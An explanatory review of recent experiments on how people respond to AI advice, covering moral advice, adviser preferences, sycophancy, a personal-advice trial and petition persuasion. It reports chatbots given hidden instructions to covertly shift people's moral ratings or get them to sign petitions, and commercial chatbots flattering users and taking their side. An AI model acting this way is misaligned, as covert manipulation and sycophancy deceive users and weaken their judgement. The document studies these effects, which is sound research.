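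Deontological advice, which appealed to moral rules such as the one against killing, raised the odds of a rule-following choice by a factor of 1.75 when participants thought it came from an AI and 1.78 when they thought it came from a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, this means the probability of a rule-following choice rose from about 42% to about 56%. Utilitarian advice, which favoured the best overall outcome, had no clear effect whether participants thought it came from an AI (odds ratio 0.98) or a human (1.09).

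This asymmetry is hard to explain by simple deference, since people who adopted whatever the adviser recommended would have followed both kinds of advice. Wolff suggests that spelling out the case for harming someone may draw attention to how uncomfortable it is. But in the trolley dilemma studied by Krügel and colleagues, participants followed advice to push the stranger even when it came with an argument, so this can't be the full explanation.

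In Wolff's later experiments, AI and human advice again had similar effects, including on everyday dilemmas. When the two advisers disagreed, participants chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. Participants who had already decided often changed their decision when the advice opposed it.

Wolff, Landes and colleagues, and Krügel and colleagues each showed people the same AI-written text and varied only its stated source. They found that people don't discount such text much when they know an AI wrote it. A real friend or counsellor would know the person, ask questions and write something different. These experiments can't show whether that kind of advice has more influence or leads to better thinking.

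### Chatbots told to change people's minds

An adviser that offers reasons can still be manipulative if it chooses them to push someone in a particular direction. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested such an adviser on 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot ran on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro model.

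Each participant rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act, with secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. It was told to use questions and comparisons, for example by bringing up the pressure someone was under or the harm they might have foreseen, and never to reveal its aim. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again two weeks later.

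| Ratings of immorality (1–9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report very large standardised effects, up to *d* = 2.27 in the text (2.07 in the abstract), but these figures are unreliable because they come from only 26 people. The raw changes of half a point to a point and a half are easier to interpret. Teng and colleagues also write in the abstract that the effect grew over the two weeks, but ratings two weeks after the conversation did not differ significantly from those straight after it.

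The design makes it hard to tell persuasion from ordinary drift in people's ratings, and a larger sample would not have solved this. Ratings vary from day to day, so someone who gives an act an unusually harsh 8 will tend to give it a milder rating next time, even without talking to a chatbot. This drift, known as regression to the mean, would look like persuasion because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues checked for it by splitting the control acts into those with high and low first ratings. The control ratings didn't drift over the five minutes of the conversation, so the immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Some of the change that remained after two weeks would therefore probably have happened without the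 chatbot.

It is also unclear how much the chatbot's hidden aim mattered. The control chatbot never discussed the acts, and a fair discussion might also lead harsh judges to soften and lenient ones to become stricter, because they had considered more of the facts. Rahman and colleagues found that even neutral chats can temporarily shift people's values. A fairer control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same acts without trying to change anyone's judgment.

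Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the manipulation. But nobody asked them directly, and someone could find a chatbot convincing about pets without thinking it impartial about nepotism. The change in moral judgement had little practical consequence within the experiment. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted only slightly after the conversation, and two weeks later the overall difference from the control acts had disappeared.

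The study suggests that a persuasive chatbot might have lasting effects, but a larger experiment should test this. If the effects do last, persuading people with reasons is less safe than it seems when contrasted with deference. Someone who has heard only the mitigating circumstances may understand why they have become more lenient, yet hold a view they would reject after hearing the other side.

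### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

People also care about reasons when they choose an adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) asked 121 people in the US and UK to compare three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas, using advice written by GPT-5.5. The researchers measured each participant's values with a short version of the questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used, then matched the advisers to those values.

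Suppose a participant cares more about kindness than achievement and has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One adviser matched these values in both its decision and its reasons, recommending the party because being there shows care. Another matched only the decision, recommending the party because it would help the participant's reputation. A third matched only the reasons, recommending staying at home because caring for a friend over the long term means not exhausting yourself.

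When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value hearing an alternative that still takes their own concerns seriously.

This preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. The adviser that agreed on both counts gained 13 percentage points relative to the one that shared only their reasons, and no adviser was clearly the favourite. Many participants preferred to use none of them, refusing help in 12% of cases when the AI would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their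 behalf. A person can reasonably welcome an adviser's disagreement without wanting it to act on that disagreement. But participants also couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so the AI's greater responsibility may not fully explain the change.

These results concern only people's willingness to rely on an adviser, since the choices were hypothetical. Park and colleagues also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values kindness might still want to stay at home and prepare, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with them was recommending what they already wanted to do.

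If the preference is genuine, the findings of Landes and colleagues are more puzzling, because stated reasons seem to affect which adviser people want but make little difference to how much its advice changes their judgments. Perhaps the reasons in the laptop dilemma were generic, while those in Park and colleagues' study appealed to each person's own values. Researchers could test this by giving people a recommendation they oppose, with reasons based on their own values, reasons based on someone else's values, or no reasons, and then measuring how much their judgments change and whether they can explain why.

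## Flattering advice and what it does to decisions

Participants in Park and colleagues' study often preferred an adviser that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision. Commercial chatbots are more inclined to agree. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user. If the accountant tells a chatbot she is leaning towards taking the job, a sycophantic reply might praise her ambition, call the move sensible and list mostly reasons to go.

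Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how such replies affect people, but both findings can be true, mainly because the researchers compared sycophantic advice with different things. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophantic replies make people surer that they are in the right and less willing to make amends after a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot drew people away from the choices they had first leaned towards.

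### How often chatbots take the user's side

Early research measured sycophancy as agreement with false claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues study social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you."

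The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to the paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The first test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. GPT-4o labelled each answer according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers then calculated

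action endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers)

Human answers affirmed users 39% of the time. The paper's headline result is that models did so 49% more often. This appears to mean 49 percentage points more, or about 88% for the models, because the paper's charts show differences from the 39% baseline.

The formula leaves out answers that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position in only 885 of its 3,027 answers, so the 88% describes less than a third of what it wrote. When the researchers counted every answer, nearly all the models still endorsed users more than people did, although two of the smaller models did not if only explicit endorsements counted.

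The second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it sounds, because the models had to pick one of two verdicts and a coin toss would have produced about the same figure. When the models could answer freely, the figure was 56%.

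The third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among answers that took a clear position, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. The researchers had no human answers to compare with these.

### Imagined and remembered conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, all using GPT-4o. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four r/AmITheAsshole posts. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a reply in the same style that agreed with the Reddit users and argued that the participant was in the wrong.

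In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each conflict resembled one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The supportive version endorsed users about as often as the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations.

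Participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves. The table shows how much the supportive replies changed these ratings compared with the disapproving replies.

| Difference on a 1–7 scale | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
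|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about their own conflict than about a stranger's. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of messages contained an apology or an admission of fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one. The researchers did not check whether anyone with a real conflict later apologised.

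A warm, chatty style was not detectably more persuasive than a neutral one in changing these judgements. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them trust it more but did not detectably change its effect on their judgements, which matches what Landes and colleagues and Wolff found for moral advice.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann studied how consulting a chatbot, rather than nobody, changes people's choices. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. They took the tasks from an earlier project in behavioural economics, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much money to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Seven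 tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to a chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and each chat lasted two and a half to four minutes. The user's first message normally stated the leaning, so the chatbot could tell the user what they wanted to hear.

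The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann used another LLM to identify the considerations it raised, and 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with the extra instruction.

To measure the effect on choices, the researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same task. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and about 0.81 apart after the ordinary chat, so the gap narrowed by roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in only ten, even by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The one borderline case of widening concerned how much people would pay for coffee.

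After the more sycophantic chat, the gap between people with opposite leanings was about the same as with no chat. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the moderating effect of the advice but did not widen the gap.

Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Most (85%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would widen it. The result may not apply to decisions outside the 30 tasks, where the experts' intuitions may be better.

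### How both findings can be true

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Disapproving reply or chatbot | No chat |
| Subject | Who was to blame in a personal conflict | 30 mostly economic decisions |
| Incentive | Flat payment for taking part | Bonuses of a few dollars on most tasks |
| Main outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | The choice itself |

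In the chats about real conflicts, participants' ratings of how far they had been in the right averaged roughly 5.2 after talking to a supportive chatbot and 4.2 after a disapproving one. The main difficulty in interpreting this gap is that nobody gave a rating without a chat. If people who had talked to no one would have averaged 5.2, the criticism caused the whole gap, and if they would have averaged 4.2, the flattery did. If they would have averaged 6, both chatbots lowered the ratings.

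Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They tried neutral replies, but people often read these as support. A group that rated their conflict without talking to a chatbot would have avoided the problem.

The two studies agree where they can be compared directly. Both found that people stay more attached to their initial position after a more sycophantic reply than after a less sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues' design could not show that ordinary chatbots leave people more stubborn than no chatbot does, which is the only finding that would have put the two studies in conflict.

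The subject of the advice also matters. A chatbot has information about how tax brackets work, so it can correct someone's estimate even while complimenting them. In a quarrel, it usually lacks the other person's side because it has only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were also less likely to consider that side. On moral tasks alone, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations. This effect was not statistically significant, but it was also not clearly different from the effect on other tasks. Even the moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that sycophancy might do more harm in decisions closer to people's identities.

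Incentives may have widened the difference. Many of the economic tasks paid people more for better decisions, and few people's self-image depends much on a tax estimate. Someone who has upset their partner has a self-image to protect, and the experiment didn't reward people for admitting fault.

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on choices, but it did make people 0.12 standard deviations more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. If they had measured only confidence, their results would have looked more like those of Cheng and colleagues.

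### How one-sided advice can moderate a view

A list of mostly supportive reasons could make someone less committed if most of the reasons that are new to her oppose her leaning. Suppose the accountant is leaning towards the new job and can think of four reasons to go and one to stay. The chatbot lists six reasons to go and four to stay, including all five she already had. The list is 60% in favour of going, close to the slant that Conlon and Schwardmann measured. But of the five reasons that are new to her, two favour going and three favour staying. The share of reasons on her side has fallen from 80% to 60%, and if she counts them all equally, going now leads by two reasons instead of three.

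The arithmetic shows that a slanted list can moderate someone's view, but Conlon and Schwardmann's data don't suggest that this happened. In the example, three of the four opposing reasons are new, compared with two of the six supporting ones. If that were typical, each opposing reason a chatbot raised should have moved people more, on average, than each supporting one. In the ordinary chats, each additional supporting reason was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing reason with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. If anything, supporting reasons mattered more, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.09). This evidence isn't conclusive because the researchers did not assign the reasons at random. A user who argues hard for their leaning may both draw out more supporting reasons and be harder to move.

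The explanation they favour is that chatbots convey useful information and that users allow for the flattery. They set this out in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the accountant would put $700 of $1,000 into a stock fund and her partner would put in $300. A chatbot's honest estimate of the best amount is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards whatever each user already favours, so it suggests $600 to her and $400 to him. If both expect a slant of $100, they correct for it and arrive at $500. If each then moves a fifth of the way towards that figure, she invests $660 and he invests $340. The gap between them has shrunk from $400 to $320. In general,

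change in gap = weight on advice × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

which here gives 0.2 × [2 × (100 − 100) − 400] = −$80.

If the couple expected a slant of $100 but the chatbot's was $300, the formula gives no change in the gap between them. A larger slant from the chatbot would widen it. This resembles the experiment, in which the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth and the more sycophantic one had little effect.

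The formula also shows that advice can bring people together even if they take the flattery at face value, because advice that leans towards a user can still be more moderate than the user is. If the couple expected no slant, she would move from $700 towards $600 and he would move from $300 towards $400, and the gap would still shrink, to $360.

The evidence that people discount flattery is weak. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (0.26 versus 0.10 standard deviations), which would fit with experience teaching people to discount praise. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not ask participants how much slant they expected. The experiments with biased writing assistants also cast doubt on this explanation, since most participants did not notice the bias and warnings did not help them resist it.

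There is better evidence that information played a part. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Choices did not converge more in longer chats or in chats where the chatbot asked more questions, so extra thinking time is an unlikely explanation.

### Whether people reasoned better

Neither study examined people's reasoning directly. The most relevant evidence from Cheng and colleagues is about what the chatbot wrote. If a reply leaves out why the other person might see things differently, the user doesn't get information they need, whoever was at fault. But Cheng and colleagues did not test whether participants could describe the other person's view afterwards.

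The imagined conflicts provide at least a rough standard, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The real conflicts have no such standard, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which a reasonable person could take either side. The disapproving chatbot condemned participants whatever they had done, though some had presumably done little wrong. For someone whose partner objects to all their friendships, becoming more willing to apologise could be a mistake.

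Conlon and Schwardmann have firmer evidence for the seven tasks with correct answers. People's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat than without a chat, although some participants may simply have copied a figure from the chatbot.

For the other 23 tasks, the evidence that AI advice helped is that people felt more certain they had made the best decision for themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment", but certainty is a poor basis for that claim. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on these tasks more than the ordinary one did (0.19 versus 0.12 standard deviations), but it was no better at reducing errors on the tasks with correct answers.

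People's forecasts can also converge without becoming more accurate. In one task, a company earned $75,000 last year, and a formula in the instructions implies that it will earn $84,000 this year. Suppose one person correctly forecasts $84,000 and another forecasts $110,000. After a chat, each moves $6,000 towards the other, to $90,000 and $104,000. The gap has shrunk from $26,000 to $14,000, but the average error is still $13,000, and the person who was right has lost the $3 bonus for an accurate forecast.

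The same thing can happen in personal decisions, where there is no formula for detecting it. Someone who is leaning towards leaving a partner who frightens them may be right. A chatbot that adds three sensible-sounding reasons to stay would moderate their view and might put them in danger.

### Why people like flattery, up to a point

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the supportive replies. Those who discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot rated the quality of its answers 9% higher than participants who used the disapproving chatbot rated theirs. They also rated it 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for integrity, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

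The researchers suggest several reasons. People like to have their views confirmed and to think of themselves as decent, and a supportive reply satisfies both wishes without requiring them to change. Earlier studies also found that people judge an algorithm to be fairer when it decides in their favour.

Flattery can also pass for an impartial opinion. In the preprint's analysis of participants' written comments, 7% of those with the supportive chatbot and 8% of those with the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased, which is not a significant difference. This is a particular problem for advice because people often ask for it to get an outside view, and a user who hears their own opinion repeated may mistake it for a second, independent one. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

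Developers train models partly to produce answers that users rate highly. If users prefer agreeable answers and rate them higher, training can make models more sycophantic without anyone intending it. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little commercial reason to correct this, and conclude that regulators should require tests for sycophancy before release.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results make a runaway process look less likely. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again for a later task, and extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a borderline result. The choice had real consequences for a random 1% of participants, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked only about intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages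 to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy in newer ones.

Much of the apparent conflict again comes from the choice of comparison group. People prefer a chatbot that supports them to one that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable, but this doesn't mean they want more praise than ordinary chatbots already give. Both studies measured reactions to brief encounters, so they can't show how people's tastes or judgement change over months of using a sycophantic model.

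## Whether people act on personal advice, and with what result

Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone apologised after their chats. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people two to three weeks after a conversation what they had done, and about three-quarters said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran the trial. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported that people rated an AI adviser well above a human one, but neither adviser detectably changed how they divided real money.

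### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or thought they had picked the wrong career. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, participants spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the control condition, they talked to it about a hobby or interest.

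The eight advice conditions combined three differences in the chatbot's hidden instructions (2 × 2 × 2). Some versions had only brief safety instructions, while others had a long list, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to experts when necessary. Some could offer any advice a good friend might, while others had to suggest specific steps, like avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed. Some versions had the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers, and others did not.

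A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any it judged harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and classed 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written as potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore shows how people respond to advice that is mostly sound.

About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Within the personal-problem group, the figure was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it did not, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The instructions about safety and specific steps made no clear difference. Personalisation may not always have the same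 effect, since *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that people's receptiveness to advice varied with how it was personalised.

The result does not seem limited to GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, an August 2026 version of the paper covers 6,474 people and adds Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% of people in the advice conditions reported following the advice, compared with 55.4% in the control group.

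### Why the gap tells more than the headline

The hobby chats show that the 75.6% can't be taken as the share of people whom the chatbot prompted to act. The control chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most participants later said they had followed them. Evidently, many people will say they followed advice even when they had no problem to solve.

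The 16-point gap is more informative because it removes whatever the two groups had in common. Participants who wanted to please the researchers, or who counted any loosely related action as following the advice, were presumably about as common in both groups. The gap therefore measures how much more people followed advice after discussing a personal problem with a chatbot set up to help with it. The researchers' 95% interval for the gap runs from 10 to 22 points.

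Even the gap does not measure how far the advice changed people's behaviour, because the control group also received suggestions, but on other topics. The advice chatbots made more suggestions per reply, which gave people more chances to follow at least one and may have widened the gap. However, trying a new board game is easier than confronting a manager, which may have narrowed it.

To measure how much the advice changed behaviour, researchers would need to know what people would have done without it. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people in the accountant's position to talk to their partners before replying to the firm, and 75 do so. If 70 of them would have done so anyway, the advice changed what five people did. The trial did not measure this baseline, because it had no group that faced the same problems without advice and later reported whether they had taken the same steps.

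The answers are also self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good. A partner's account or a record of a doctor's appointment would be stronger evidence. Participants could answer only yes or no, so someone who received five tips for sleeping better and skipped one evening coffee could truthfully say yes.

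### Serious problems and high stakes

People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to say they followed the advice. Those with very severe problems were the least likely, but about 62% of them still said they did. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice said they followed it, and the share did not clearly fall as the stakes rose.

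Luettgau and colleagues think people may have shown poor judgement, because they did not seem to become more cautious when more depended on the advice. That is a reasonable worry about chatbots in general, but the trial can't confirm it, because very little of this advice was clearly bad. Someone whose job is making them ill, for example, may be right to follow advice to look for another, even though the stakes are high. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, the researchers would have had to give some participants bad advice about their health or marriage, which would have been hard to justify.

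The best predictor of whether people followed the advice was whether they intended to right after the chat. People also followed advice more often when it surprised them. Sycophancy overall had no clear relationship with whether they followed it, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery and validation-seeking replies to following it more often. These correlations may not be causal. For example, someone eager for change might both get more encouragement from a chatbot and be more willing to act.

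### Well-being two to three weeks later

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower, relative to their starting level, than those who had discussed a hobby. The difference was small, since such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

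Luettgau and colleagues write that both kinds of conversation gave people a temporary lift, which had faded by the follow-up. The temporary reduction in well-being that the paper's abstract attributes to advice is relative to the hobby chat.

Participants whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 points higher at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than participants who had discussed hobbies. People who said they had followed personal advice improved by 0.11 points more than people who said they had not. The corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17 points, so the 0.11-point difference does not show that the personal advice itself worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion benefits people, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

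The researchers also checked for harm to individuals with short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. About 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse between the first session and the follow-up, and the rates were similar in every condition, including the hobby chat.

The trial gives fairly good evidence that a single conversation about a personal problem leaves people, on average, not much happier three weeks later than a conversation about a hobby does. But it had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. Following up after three weeks also suits some problems better than others. Advice about sleep could help within days, but someone who has just resigned might feel worse for months and still be glad they did it two years later.

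### Dividing £97 with a charity

Maier and colleagues studied a much smaller decision, but observed the choice itself. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate, if they won, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision.

The researchers recruited 600 people through the same online service that Luettgau and colleagues used, and 572 remained after exclusions. They randomly assigned participants to decide alone, discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, or discuss it with another participant. A further group served as the human advisers. Those who received advice stated a non-binding amount before making their choice, while those who decided alone only made the choice.

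Human and AI advisers received similar instructions, which explained the lottery and gave an example of someone keeping £50 and donating £47. The researchers did not ask either kind of adviser to encourage or discourage giving. They told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it. The main results were the same among those who did.

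| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Rated trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rated rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Rated sycophancy (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

Participants clearly preferred the AI to an anonymous stranger who was paid to give advice, and rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality. The stranger wrote 65 words. The AI wrote eight times as much, gave more facts about the charity and justified its recommendations more often. The experiment shows little about how the AI would compare with a friend or relative.

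None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that advice had no effect. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that talking to the AI could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1. A £10 reduction would be a third of what people gave when they decided alone.

### A fairer test of sycophancy

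The experiment also addresses a weakness in earlier comparisons of human and AI sycophancy. Maier and colleagues point out that most of the human answers Cheng and colleagues used came from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. Paid strangers have less reason to be combative, but they still affirmed people's plans much less often than ChatGPT did.

Part of this gap may exist because the human advisers engaged less with the person's plan, rather than because they disagreed with it more. Only 3% of them challenged the plan, and none of the AI advisers did. The remaining half of the human advisers were neutral or wrote nothing relevant to the plan, which is easy to do in 65 words.

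Participants who rated their adviser as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI (correlations of about −0.4). This is consistent with the worry that people may be less wary of an adviser who agrees with them. But the sycophancy ratings covered whether the advice matched the participant's first opinion, so a high rating could reflect either flattery or honest agreement.

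The AI also adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In live conversations, it suggested a specific donation 64% of the time, and these suggestions averaged £36.70. Human advisers who named an amount suggested almost the same, £35.90 on average. Testing the model on its own would therefore have poorly predicted the advice it gave people.

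Maier and colleagues suggest that people donated similar amounts with either adviser because the recommendations were similar. That is plausible, but it does not explain why neither group's donations differed from those of people who decided alone. The suggested amounts were higher than the average donation in every group, so donations might have been expected to rise if people had simply adopted the advice.

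### Following advice without changing course

The two studies measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Suppose someone plans to donate £30, tells the chatbot, hears that £30 is a thoughtful choice and donates £30. If a researcher later asked whether they had followed the advice, they could truthfully say yes. In the study by Maier and colleagues, 87% of AI advisers affirmed the person's plan. If the researchers had asked participants whether they followed the advice, they might have found a rate as high as the trial's, even though donations would have been the same without the advice.

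Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people said their actions matched the advice, while Maier and colleagues measured whether advice changed what people chose. Some of the 75.6% who reported following advice in the Luettgau trial may therefore have already planned to do what the chatbot recommended. Prior plans are unlikely to explain all of these cases, because people followed surprising advice more often, and advice to do what someone already planned is rarely surprising.

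The decisions also differed. People in the trial had a problem they presumably wanted to solve, and a chatbot could suggest a first step they had not considered. In the lottery, people already knew the options, and being more generous left them with less money. They also talked to the AI for only four minutes on average. They had just named an amount, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and that first amount was by far the best predictor of their final one.

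The average donation might also have stayed the same because the AI encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less. Conlon and Schwardmann could test for this because they also knew which way people leaned in the group that decided without a chat. Maier and colleagues could not, because they did not ask the no-advice group for an initial amount.

### What happens when the AI is trying to persuade

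*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers told chatbots to persuade people to sign a real petition, on a topic such as child poverty or animal welfare, without revealing that aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, which used models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

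Signing a petition takes little effort, and the effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, people donated an average of 8p more from their own bonuses, which ranged from 50p to £4. Still, this suggests that an AI's aim matters a great deal. ChatGPT-5.5 was not instructed to change anyone's donation and mostly went along with what people planned, so its small effect is not very surprising.

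Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chatbots' effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on actions. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected in so small a sample, but the second experiment gave a similar result. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

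This may help explain why people in the donation experiment found the AI so convincing but didn't act differently. It supplied facts, which seem to change opinions more readily than behavior. The petition chats also changed actions mostly among people who already supported the cause. Participants in the Security Institute's trial may have been in a similar position, since someone who already wants to sleep better may need only encouragement and a plan.

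### Liking advice, acting on it and being better off

The donation experiment found a strong preference for AI but no detectable effect on choices. By contrast, in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, participants moved their rankings closer to the AI's with no detectable change in how they rated the AI. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could miss both results.

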